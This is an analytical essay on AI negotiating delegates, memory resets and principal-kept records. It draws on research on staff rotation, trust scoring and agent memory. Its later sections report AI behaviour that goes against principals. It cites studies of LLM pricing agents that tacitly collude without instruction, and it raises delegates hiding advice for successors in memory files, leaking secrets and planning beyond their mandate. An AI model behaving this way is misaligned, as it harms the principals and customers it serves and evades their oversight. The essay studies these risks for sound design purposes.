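People's experience also affects the instructions they give their own agents. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people how willing they were to authorise various tactics, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Their measure of deception covers lying, withholding information and using negative emotions to manipulate the other side.

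In the first study, of 741 people, those instructing an agent approved of deception more than those who imagined negotiating themselves (4.17 versus 3.86). People with more negotiating experience also approved of it more, but the correlation was weak (0.16) and appeared mainly among those who imagined negotiating themselves. In a second study, of 173 people, worse past experiences were associated with greater approval only after the researchers controlled for how much experience people had.

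The third study tested cause and effect. The 190 participants chose tactics for their agent, then spent ten minutes bargaining on IAGO with an agent that supposedly represented someone else. Some of these agents were tough and opened with extreme demands, while others were fair. Participants could then revise the tactics they had chosen.

| Average approval of deception | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
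| Met a tough agent | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| Met a fair agent | 4.30 | 3.99 |

The two groups' changes differed significantly (p = 0.02). The fall after meeting a fair agent was significant by itself (p = 0.03), but the rise after meeting a tough one was not (p = 0.16). Some of the difference could be chance, since the group that met fair agents started higher. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

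None of the agents lied, so participants weren't simply copying a trick they had just seen. The tough agents also earned more (36.6 points compared with 32.0), so their owners would have seen no sign of a problem in that session's score.

In this study, the principal remembered earlier negotiations. A buyer who has a bad experience with a seller's tough delegate may give their own next delegate more freedom to deceive. Erasing the delegate's memory would not prevent this, because the buyer's new instructions would already reflect the experience. The participants were also instructing agents to negotiate with other people, so a third party could be deceived because of the seller's toughness.

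### What a reset would erase

Equalist can ask someone to repay a favour only if it remembers doing it. If its owner reset it after every session, it would treat each one as the first, and the person would have little reason to remind it of the debt. If it repeated its first score in all three sessions, it would total 73.5 points instead of 89.7, about the same as the baseline's 72.8.

A favour the seller's delegate owes the buyer could cause more trouble than one the buyer owes. If the seller wipes the delegate's memory before anyone records the promise, the next delegate will break it without knowing. The buyer will still remember the promise, and will see no difference between this delegate and the program that asked for favours and never returned them.

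## What organisations gain and lose by rotating human negotiators

Organisations lose negotiators when salespeople change jobs, and some employers deliberately move staff so that nobody deals with the same outsiders for too long. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, describes customs administrations that move officials between offices at regular intervals. Like a software delegate whose memory has been reset, the new person lacks the predecessor's memories, while the people on the other side keep theirs.

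### Trust in a person and trust in a firm

When an account manager leaves, the supplier loses more goodwill if the buyer trusted the manager rather than the firm. Zaheer and Harris (2006) define trust between organisations as the extent to which the members of one organisation share a trusting attitude towards another. In *Does Trust Matter?*, Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) measured this separately from trust between individuals in 107 pairs of buyers and suppliers in the electrical equipment industry. The two kinds of trust were related but distinct, and they played different roles in negotiation and in how well the exchange worked. A successor therefore probably inherits some, but not all, of the buyer's trust. Gulati and Sytch (2008) list the study among several that link trust with cheaper negotiations and less conflict. These are correlations, and firms may also come to trust each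 other because their dealings go well.

Broschak (2004) found that when managers left advertising agencies or their clients, their departure made the agency and client more likely to part. Broschak and Davis-Blake note that earlier research on agencies had found no such effect for top managers, so the effect may depend on who leaves. *With or Without You* therefore distinguishes executives from the "exchange managers" who handle a client's account.

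Some clients seem to follow a manager who changes agencies. Broschak and Niehans (2006), in *Social Structure, Employee Mobility, and the Circulation of Client Ties*, found that clients were more likely to move to an agency that had hired exchange managers from their old one, especially if the new agency had equal or higher status. This could be partly because agencies hire managers when they expect to win the account. Bermiss and Greenbaum (2016), in *Loyal to Whom?*, describe the resulting dilemma for employers, since a manager's close friendship with a client can steady the business relationship but can also make it more likely to end.

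These studies probably overstate what a firm loses by rotating staff on a schedule, because a manager who moves to another account can introduce the successor and answer questions for months, while one who has quit may be working for a competitor.

### What a relationship between rose traders is worth

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) estimates the value of the relationships between Kenyan rose exporters and foreign buyers. Roses spoil quickly, so a court can't tell whether they arrived in bad condition or the buyer is lying to avoid paying. Of the 74 producers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on volume, quality and delivery schedule.

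Exporters can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices jump before Valentine's Day, while most regular buyers pay the same price all year. *The value of international business relationships*, the researchers' article for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, infers a relationship's minimum value from the largest temptation to cheat that it has survived. Suppose an exporter has promised 1,000 roses at 12 cents each and the auction pays 20 cents. The exporter could gain $80 by selling at the auction, and the buyer could gain $120 by taking the roses and refusing to pay. If neither cheats, their future dealings must be worth at least $200 to them combined, which is the auction value of the roses.

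Macchiavello and Morjaria did this calculation with customs records of every rose shipment. For 189 relationships, the minimum value averaged 384% of a normal week's revenue. Baker and colleagues compared temptation with future gains in the same way in their model of unwritten promises, and the traders behaved much as that model predicts. When auction prices in the most tempting week were 1% higher than expected, the pair traded about 0.94% fewer roses, which kept the total temptation almost constant.

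Relationships also became more valuable with age. Within a given relationship, doubling the number of past shipments went with a value about 53% higher. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this as learning. The buyer starts with a belief θ that the exporter is reliable, and an unreliable exporter fails on any delivery with probability λ. After *n* successful deliveries in a row, the buyer's belief is

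θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)ⁿ)

If θ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the belief rises to 74% after ten deliveries and to nearly 99% after forty.

To test this explanation, they used the violence that followed Kenya's disputed election of December 2007. Producers in the affected regions were missing half of their workers on average, compared with 1% elsewhere. The violence was unrelated to exporters' relationships with their buyers, so it showed which buyers exporters put first when they couldn't supply everyone. Exporters in the affected regions cut their auction sales by about 50% but their sales to regular buyers by only about 16%, even though the auctions paid more than most regular buyers.

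Exporters made more effort for some regular buyers than for others. Deliveries held up better as the number of past shipments rose to about 500, and worse beyond that. This may be because a new relationship is worth little, while a buyer who is already certain that an exporter is reliable will forgive one missed delivery.

Macchiavello and Morjaria tracked firms rather than the people who worked for them, so they can't show what a buyer would lose by replacing its purchasing manager. But in their model, a count of successful deliveries captures everything the buyer has learned about the exporter. A new manager could find that count in the company's files and trust the exporter as much as the previous manager did.

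### Past dealings without future work

Long relationships might also save money because people get used to working together, whether or not they expect to meet again. If so, replacing a negotiator would waste that experience. *The Role of Repeated Interactions* (Gil and Marion, 2009) tests how much past dealings are worth when there is little future work to share.

California's transport department awards highway contracts to the lowest sealed bid and requires each bidder to list its main subcontractors. Gil and Marion studied 5,120 of these auctions from 1996 to 2005. For each bid, they counted how often the contractor had used the listed subcontractors on projects it had won before. Their estimates imply that a contractor with ten such past dealings bid about 2.6% less than it would have with none.

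They then looked at how many contracts the department would auction in the same district over the following year. Ten past dealings lowered the bid by roughly 2.7% if 20 contracts were coming up. If none were, the estimated reduction was about 1.2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013), the published version, reaches the same conclusion.

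It is usually hard to tell whether the prospect of future work makes a partnership succeed or a successful partnership leads to more work. Here, the amount of upcoming work depended on the state's need for roads, not on how well two firms got on. Contracts one to two years away made no clear difference to the value of past dealings, which suggests that busy districts weren't simply more competitive.

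If the benefit comes mostly from future work, a firm can replace its negotiator and keep most of the benefit, because the future work belongs to the firm. The estimate of 1.2% is still consistent with some benefit from familiarity. Gil and Marion also had no data on local governments' road contracts, so some contractors who appeared to have no future work together may have expected plenty.

### Bribery between strangers

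Two people who deal with each other for years can also help each other at their employers' expense. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory game and was later published in a journal as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

Each round had three steps:

1. A "firm" could offer an "official" up to nine talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm two more.
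2. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount. There was also a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out.
3. The official chose between two decisions. The honest one paid 36 talers to each of them. The other paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other participants 3.

When the firm paid a bribe of six talers and the official made the dishonest decision, each ended up with 48 talers, 12 more than from an honest round with no bribe. The other participants lost 48 talers between them. But once the official had the bribe, the honest decision paid the official six talers more than the dishonest one. The firm could punish an official who did this by offering nothing next time, but only if it met the same official again rather than a different one each round.

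Abbink matched firms and officials at random in each of 30 rounds and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which the pairs stayed together.

| | Same pairs throughout | Random pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Dishonest decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Random matching reduced bribes by 44% and dishonest decisions by 67%. Dishonest decisions fell further than bribes because officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. Abbink used the same software and nearly the same instructions as in the earlier experiment, but didn't assign people at random to the two versions, so differences between the participants could explain some of the effect. Even with random matching, one decision in seven was dishonest. Rotation is therefore a weaker defence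 against a bribe that pays for a single favour.

Later experiments found more consistent effects of rotation on officials than on firms. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, while Chinese firms responded differently.

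### Bad news before a handover

A delegate may also hide its own mistakes. In the monthly trade, a delegate that settled for 48 could report that the buyer was unusually tough, and the seller would have no easy way to check. If a successor got 57 from the same buyer the next month, the seller would start to doubt the first report.

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found this pressure among 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a business and rated its risk every month. After a couple of years, a poor rating also reflected badly on the officer who had been managing the loan.

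The bank's policy recommended that an officer deal with the same business for no more than three years. In the first two and a half years, fewer than 5% of pairings ended in any given month, but a pairing that reached month 34 had a 58% chance of ending within three months. The timing depended on when the pairing had begun, not on how the business was doing, so Hertzberg and colleagues could measure how officers' ratings changed as a handover approached. They used other banks' ratings of the same business to allow for changes in its finances.

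At the end of the second year, businesses rated 2 were no more likely to default than businesses rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, they were 28 percentage points more likely to. The officers had been giving risky businesses good ratings, and corrected those ratings when a successor might soon look at the accounts.

Officers who ended up keeping their clients made the same corrections, so the prospect of a successor was enough to prompt them. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from each business's accounts and repayment history, showed no such change, so the businesses hadn't become easier to judge. Hertzberg and colleagues published the study in 2010.

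The officers' careers help explain their behaviour. An officer who downgraded a business in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer businesses. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no penalty. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, didn't change their ratings as the handover approached.

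More frequent handovers might have improved honesty, but Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that the bank didn't rotate officers more often because those who will soon move on have less reason to learn the things about a business that are hard to write down. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, find that rotation hurts performance when a loan depends on personal judgement that nobody can verify. In such cases, they argue, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one caused a failure, so both can get away with doing less.

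### Mayors who stay another term

The longest relationships in this research are between Italian mayors and local builders. Coviello and Gagliarducci's *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* analysed 28,058 auctions for public works between 2000 and 2005. A city engineer sets the maximum price, and firms compete by offering a percentage discount on it. A manager appointed by the mayor runs the auction.

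A simple comparison of new and long-serving mayors would be misleading, because voters may remove the worst ones, or corrupt mayors may be better at getting re-elected. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore compared cities where the mayor narrowly won another term with cities where the mayor narrowly lost. With the same mayor in office for another term:

- the number of bidders fell by 11.48%
- the winning discount fell by 5.7%, which added about €3,426 to the cost of an average €540,000 project
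- the largest share of contracts going to any one firm rose by 25.6%, or about six percentage points from an average of 25%

They checked these results using a March 1993 law that limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms already under way. Mayors elected just before the law could be re-elected twice, and those elected just after it only once. Comparing these two groups, which should otherwise have been alike, gave similar results.

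The extra cost is small, about 0.6% of the price. The pattern fits collusion, but Coviello and Gagliarducci had no direct evidence of it. Two of their findings count against another explanation, that experienced mayors might have chosen builders who charged more for better work. Projects under longer-serving mayors had longer delays, and these mayors' cities also paid more for goods and services, whose quality varies less.

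Some of the effect may come from replacing more than one person. New mayors were more likely to replace the manager who ran the auctions, and a mayor who defeats the incumbent may bring in other staff and different priorities, so a firm that changes only its negotiator might see a smaller benefit.

### What differs when the delegate is software

Abbink points out that rotated officials need time to settle into each new job, and that an employer may have to pay more for staff who can do several jobs. An experienced negotiator may also leave with unwritten knowledge and some of the clients. A software delegate can't take a client to a competitor, and its successor can read the whole file in moments. A principal could therefore replace a software delegate after every deal, whereas the bank waited three years. But apart from the bribery experiments, little of this research covers such frequent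 handovers.

The bank's results also depend on career concerns, which software may lack. Its officers corrected their ratings because a successor could damage their careers. A delegate that exists for one deal has no career to protect, so the threat of a successor gives it no reason to be honest, though it also has less reason to hide a mistake. The principal can still benefit from a fresh look, since a new delegate, like a new loan officer, has no past decisions to defend. Unlike a new officer, though, the new delegate may be a copy of the same software and misjudge a buyer in the same way as the last one.

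Counterparts can also predict a copy of the same software more easily than they can predict a new colleague. Abbink expects rotation to work partly because a firm can't tell how an unfamiliar official will respond to a bribe. A buyer who discovers in March that a certain story gets a discount from the seller's software can tell the same story in April. The seller would have to change the software or the mandate, as well as wipe the memory, to make its delegates as hard to predict as a series of different people.

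## Can a record kept by the principal replace a remembering agent?

A new loan officer at the Argentine bank could read a client's past ratings and still form a fresh opinion. A record kept by the principal would put each new software delegate in the same position. If this works, the principal gets most of the value of memory without having to keep the same negotiator.

### The case for a separate file

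DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four rules for AI agents that store memories of what they have done. Users should be able to understand the memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. DeChant expects memory to make agents better at planning but harder to understand, and adds that stored memories may be easier to withhold from an agent than other kinds of information. A principal can leave a folder of memories out of a session more easily than it can remove what a model learned in training.

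Developers can already buy something close to this. Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* describes agents that lose everything they built up when a session ends. To carry information between sessions, a developer attaches a "memory store", a set of text documents that the agent opens like ordinary files. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can make a store read-only, export it, restore an earlier version or redact passages, and a log shows which agent and session each memory came from. A seller who put the buyer's file in a read-only store would meet all four of DeChant's rules, but a store that the agent can also write to breaks the last one.

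By choosing what the delegate reads, the principal also limits what it can reveal. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which is separate from the price-game experiments by Liu and colleagues, 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and second-hand sales for a simulated person. Each model's instructions included the person's reservation value and, on average, about five sensitive facts. Depending on the model, the reservation value was revealed in 2% to 80% of sessions.

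In this benchmark, a counterpart that learns the limit offers exactly that amount and never improves the offer. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average, but it captured nothing when Liu added one sentence to make it state its limit. Real counterparts may be less ruthless, and Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. But telling a delegate to be discreet may not be enough, since neither extra instructions nor a programmed guard raised the rate of faithful success by much on the one model Liu tried.

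A principal can go further and withhold its true limit from its delegate. A seller with costs of 43 could tell the delegate to accept 52 or more and to ask before taking less. If the delegate reveals its instructions, the buyer learns 52 instead of 43, and the seller still makes 9. Asking takes one turn. Liu's simulated people also approve or refuse lower offers on request, but their agents know the true limit, so the benchmark doesn't test this arrangement. Removing too much from the file can also lead to lower offers, because Liu's counterparts raise their offers when the agent produces the right receipt.

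### Twenty sessions and four numbers

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, by Sarker and colleagues, tests how much a very small record can do. Five language-model agents negotiate 20 times, each time about a new project, such as permits for freight hubs in a city. The agents represent a company, a transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. Each deal settles five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it within 15 rounds.

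One of the five parties secretly wants every negotiation to fail. It has a plausible set of public demands, and it has been told that voting with the majority when its vote won't change the result makes it look cooperative. Every session has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four honest parties, so they can reach a deal even if the saboteur votes no, but only if all four vote yes.

After each session, every agent reads the full transcript and rates the other four. In the next session, each agent receives only its four trust scores, each between 0 and 1, and not the transcript. This isn't strictly a record kept by the principal, because the agents do the rating. But a principal could store the four scores and give them to a new copy of the agent with the same effect, because the negotiating model carries over nothing else.

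### How the beta score works

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of rating. In the "rubric" method, the agent calculates five measures, such as how often a party voted against proposals that narrowly failed. In the "free-form" method, it chooses its own criteria. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, devised the remaining method for online trade. If *r* is the amount of good evidence about someone and *s* the amount of bad evidence, their score is

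trust = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

This is the average of a beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a probability. A stranger scores 1/2, and someone with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10.

Sarker and colleagues have a language model count the good and bad acts in each transcript, and ordinary code does the rest. A party earns a good mark by, for example, accepting an offer that meets its own stated conditions. It earns a bad one by demanding an option and then rejecting it without explanation once someone offers it. Saying no is not a bad mark in itself. The code scales each session's marks to add up to 1, so a long session counts no more than a short one, and multiplies all older evidence by 0.9. Applied to the buyer in the monthly trade, the method might give:

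| Month | Marks | *r* | *s* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | three good, one bad | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75/3 = 0.58 |
| February | two bad | 0.675 | 1.225 | 1.675/3.9 = 0.43 |
| March | none | 0.608 | 1.103 | 1.608/3.711 = 0.43 |

February's *r* is 0.9 × 0.75, and its *s* is 0.9 × 0.25 + 1. March adds no evidence, so the score moves slightly back towards 0.5. A buyer with 20 perfect months scores 0.91, and no record, however long, can lift the score above 11/12. One wholly bad month after those 20 lowers that buyer's score to 0.82.

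A buyer could exploit this by behaving well on 20 small orders and then refusing to pay for a very large one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from larger transactions, but the version in the trust study does not do this.

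### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. The other models either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum. An agent detects the saboteur if it trusts that party less than each of the other three, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. In the main setting, where two of the honest parties are hard bargainers, all three methods reached detection rates between 82.5% and 100% by the fifth session.

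Over all 20 sessions, free-form rating was the best method for Gemini, at about 98%, and the worst for Grok, at 75% or 89% depending on the instructions. The rubric's results were reversed, at 74% to 77% for Gemini and 96% to 97% for Grok. The beta score stayed between 89.5% and 95.4% for both, so a principal who doesn't know which method suits its model could safely start with the beta score.

The rater's role also affected the ratings. In one free-form condition, Grok agents told to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average rating of 0.56, while those told to be pragmatic gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant refusal as a sign of reliability. With the beta score, the gap between the two roles never exceeded about 0.06 for any model. A seller that lets a tough delegate write the file in its own words may therefore get a flattering account of an obstructive buyer.

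### Agreement with and without the scores

Some agents received only their scores and a definition of trust. Others also received instructions on how to use them. The instructions were to treat a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties as probably close to the best available, and to treat the vote of a party that always blocks as lost. The table gives the percentage of sessions that ended in a deal, with 200 sessions per figure.

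| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta scores only | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Rubric scores only | 48.5 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Free-form scores only | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Beta scores and instructions | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric scores and instructions | 45.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
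| Free-form scores and instructions | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, and instructions | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random scores and instructions | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Scores without instructions made no statistically significant difference to either model. Even Gemini's rise from 36.5% to 48.5% could be chance. With instructions, Grok gained up to 23 points, and the honest parties' average gain over their minimums rose by 43% to 45%. Gemini, which identified the saboteur more accurately with free-form ratings, gained at most 16 points, and its gain was not significant when there were two hard bargainers.

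The last two rows of the table show controls for whether the instructions alone could explain these gains. When every party had a score of 0.5, agreement fell in three of the four cases. Random scores gave no significant improvement, but agreement for Grok with one hard bargainer still rose 10 points, so the real scores may not explain all of the 23-point gain there. In that setting, real free-form scores beat random ones by 13 points, a statistically significant difference.

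Sarker and colleagues also gave the scores that Grok had formed without instructions to Grok agents that had the instructions. Agreement with one hard bargainer rose from 35.5% to 66.0% with the beta scores, by 28 points with the rubric scores, and by 16.5 points with the free-form scores. The scores were already good enough, but the agents that formed them had failed to act on them.

In about 90% of Gemini's failed sessions with two hard bargainers, a proposal that would have satisfied every honest party lost because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting it. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur but hardly ever inferred that its own vote was therefore decisive. The lesson for a principal is to put the conclusion in the mandate as well as the evidence in the file. For example, "don't ship until this buyer has paid" is more useful than "this buyer scores 0.43".

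Beta scores, which follow an arithmetic rule, did about as well as free-form scores based on the models' own judgement. In 15 of 16 comparisons, there was no significant difference in agreement or in the honest parties' gains. The exception was Grok with scores only and one hard bargainer, where beta scores trailed free-form ones by 9.5 points. A principal can recalculate a beta score by hand and correct a miscounted mark, whereas the free-form criteria changed after almost every session.

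However, the study can't show that four numbers replace a memory, because no agent in it could read the earlier transcripts. Knowing who the saboteur is also is unusually valuable in this game, because an agent can stop seeking that player's vote, whereas a seller facing a single buyer has no such option. And a capable model may need the scores less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of sessions without them and 94% with beta scores and instructions, though with them it needed about six rounds per deal instead of seven.

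### Amazon's trial with account managers

*STARK* (Jain, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested a much richer record in real negotiations. Amazon, which employs the researchers, built the system and ran the trial. The software advised 40 account managers, who negotiated terms with vendors themselves. Of these managers, 18 had been hired within the past six months and 22 had at least three years' experience.

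STARK keeps two linked sets of notes for each manager. One records events, such as a vendor rejecting a volume discount. The other holds "insights" drawn from those events, such as a tactic the manager prefers or a recurring constraint. Each insight has a strength that rises with the number of supporting events, from about 0.67 for one to 0.94 for fifteen. A separate figure records how often acting on the insight worked. Tactics that always failed stay in the notes with a lower rank, so the software can warn against them.

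STARK can also pass insights from one manager to another. It looks for managers with similar insights and suggests what a newcomer is probably missing. It shares only the insights' names and short descriptions, along with numbers calculated from them. The conversations stay with the original manager.

Each manager made three deals with each of five vendors, for a total of 200 vendors and 600 deals over eight weeks. The three deals differed only in the assistant's memory: it had full memory in one, memory without insights from other managers in another, and no memory in the third. Jain and colleagues randomised the order of the deals for each vendor. The table shows the reductions compared with the deals without memory.

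| | Rounds of negotiation | Time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory, all managers | 18% | 15% |
| Full memory, new hires | 24% | 19% |
| Full memory, experienced managers | 13% | 11% |
| No insights from other managers, all managers | 11% | 9% |

The share of deals that met or beat the manager's target also rose by 9 percentage points with full memory. Colleagues' insights mattered most to the new hires, whose reduction in rounds shrank from 24% to 9% without them. For experienced managers, the reduction shrank only from 13% to 12%.

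A new hire is in some ways like a fresh delegate, capable but without a history, so this result supports giving newcomers a shared file. One would also expect it from Drexler's proposal to learn centrally and act locally. But the managers remembered everything, including the earlier deals with the same vendor, so the trial measures what a record adds to human memory, not what it does for a negotiator that has none. The managers' memories may also have reduced the measured effect, since a manager who learned of a constraint with STARK's help could use that knowledge in the deal without STARK.

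Other features of the study make its results less certain. The significance tests cover rounds and time but not the 9-point rise, and they assume the 200 vendors are independent although each manager handled five of them. Managers also set their own targets. Jain and colleagues don't report prices, so it's unclear how much the memory was worth in money or whether the vendors did worse.

The trial gives better evidence that such a file is practical. Each request draws on about 3,800 tokens of notes and takes less than a second, however long the manager's history. A retailer with ten thousand suppliers could give every new delegate a digest of that size. Managers could trace an insight to the events behind it, and they preferred to accept or dismiss suggestions rather than have the software act on them. However, a deleted user's influence on the shared numbers lasts until the next full retraining.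 A language model also writes, updates and deletes the notes, which DeChant's last rule would forbid if applied strictly.

### What a file leaves out

Whoever writes a record has to choose what to include before knowing what will matter later. Suppose the buyer mentions a new warehouse in March, and the delegate's summary leaves it out. When the buyer halves its orders in August, the missing remark would have explained why. DeChant notes that people learn by reinterpreting past events in light of new information. This is impossible with only a trust score and difficult with only a summary. Keeping the full transcripts makes it possible, as long as a person or a program goes back to read them.

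A written record misses knowledge that is never put into words, such as what the robot learned about reading students' faces. The robot's owner could copy its neural network to the next robot, but doing so would break DeChant's rule that users should understand the memories.

A file can't preserve a counterpart's affection for a particular negotiator either, as the clients who followed their account managers to new agencies suggest. With software, the principal can keep the same name and manner from one delegate to the next. Jøsang and Ismail warn that a participant who changes its name loses its feedback. A buyer with a score of 0.43 can therefore get back to 0.5 by changing its name, so the seller should file its records under the buyer's firm, not the delegate.

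Promises are harder to hand over. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs before the computer gave one student in each pair a choice. That student could keep €14 and leave the partner nothing, or take €10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Most had promised to choose the second option. Before they chose, Vanberg gave half of the choosers a different partner and told only the choosers about the switch. They could read the new partner's earlier conversation, and did so 96% of the time.

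Choosers who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner kept it 73% of the time. Those who switched to a partner who had received the same promise from another student read and understood the record of that promise, but honoured it only 54% of the time, about the same as the 52% for new partners who had received no promise. The choosers thought their partners' expectations were about the same whether or not there had been a switch.

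The students had no employer, and nobody told them to honour each other's promises, so a company's new sales manager might be more reliable about keeping a predecessor's promises. A software delegate might be more reliable still, since the principal can write "keep the promise made in June" into its mandate. The weak point is then the principal, who can edit the file. If a seller's delegate made the buyer a promise and no longer exists, the only record of that promise is one the seller can delete. Control over the record protects the principal from its delegate, but it also gives the counterpart less reason to believe what the delegate says.

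The seller could send the buyer a copy of every promise. The copies would settle whether a promise was made, but the buyer would still have to rely on the seller wanting to keep the buyer's business, as in Baker and colleagues' model.

### When the file is as rich as a memory

If the principal resets a delegate between sessions but gives it a record of everything a long-lived agent would have remembered, the delegate will bargain just as that agent would. The reset therefore doesn't reduce the buyer's reason to hide its budget or stop delegates from trading favours at their principals' expense.

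The principal can still remove any mention of such a favour if it notices one, which is easier in a short file. Four trust scores with two decimal places allow about 104 million combinations, fewer than the number of six-letter strings, so a delegate could hide very little in them for its successor. A digest of 3,800 tokens has room for a page or more of hidden advice. The principal also keeps more control if it compiles the file from transcripts, invoices and delivery records than if it saves the delegate's own summary.

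A detailed file can also lead a delegate to pursue aims it wasn't given. A delegate that reads "we took a loss in March to win the autumn orders" may decide to take another loss in May, though nobody asked it to plan beyond today's deal. The seller can prevent some of this by limiting the mandate to today's price and terms, and by keeping plans the delegate doesn't need out of the file.

A delegate with a file is still usefully bounded if its task ends with the deal, it can't write to the next delegate unchecked, and the principal reads and trims the file before passing it on. How much bargaining power is lost through trimming is unknown. An experiment could measure this by giving one group of agents their own notes, a second group a version edited by the principal, and a third group nothing, but neither the trust study nor Amazon's trial made that comparison.

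## What persistent memory adds to agency risk

Trimming a delegate's memory file may reduce its bargaining power, so a principal needs to know which risks this reduces. Memory could lead a delegate to act against its principal's interests in at least five ways. Two agents that keep meeting may collude. A delegate's stored experience may change its behaviour in ways nobody chose. A counterpart may plant something in the delegate's notes. The delegate may reveal secrets from one deal in another. It may also start planning for deals outside its mandate. Researchers have seen something like each of these, but mostly in pricing, coding or personal assistance rather than bargaining.

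### Collusion between agents that keep meeting

The buyer's and seller's delegates can cheat both principals by skipping tedious checks. The buyer's delegate might accept each shipment without an inspection report while the seller's delegate extends credit without checking the buyer's finances. Every deal then closes quickly, and both principals carry a risk they didn't agree to. The delegates can't cheat both principals through the price alone, because whatever one principal loses, the other gains. Delegates of two rival sellers could also keep prices high at their customers' expense, which might get their principals into trouble with competition authorities. Economists call this tacit collusion if there is no explicit agreement.

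In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested two rival firms that each used a language model to set a price in each of 300 periods. Each model received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own firm's sales and profits, and two short files of plans and insights that it had written the period before. The models couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions didn't suggest colluding. Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms that considered only the current period would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. GPT-4 charged more than 1.47 on average under both sets of instructions tested, and in some runs more than 1.92. In a repeat of the test with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

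The language models in this experiment had no memory between periods beyond what the prompt gave them, so each price came from a fresh copy that had read the market history and its predecessor's files. Resetting the delegate each period while letting it leave notes for the next copy did not prevent high prices.

The effect depends on the model and its instructions. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with one set of instructions and 29% with the other, but rarely reached the monopoly level.

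In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), programs that learned by trial and error set the lowest possible price when they could not see past prices, and higher prices the further back they could see. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, competitive pricing remains possible, but learning favours collusion, and more so the further back firms can remember.

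For language models, the kind of history seems to matter more than its length. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses an index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit. Agents that could read a raw list of past prices, including their rival's, scored close to 1. Giving them a summary instead of the list roughly halved the index, and so did hiding the rival's price. Doing both lowered it further. Shortening the raw list did not lower prices. Bichler and colleagues ran each version only five times, and the results varied a lot, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

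The result for short lists makes sense if the agents rely on the threat of a price war, since an agent needs only the latest prices to notice that its rival has undercut it. A principal who deletes old transcripts but keeps those from the last few months may therefore do little to prevent collusion. A summary looks safer, but not in every market. When one agent kept its price high, a rival that couldn't see that price still learned from its own sales that it could charge more.

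### What a reset does to collusion

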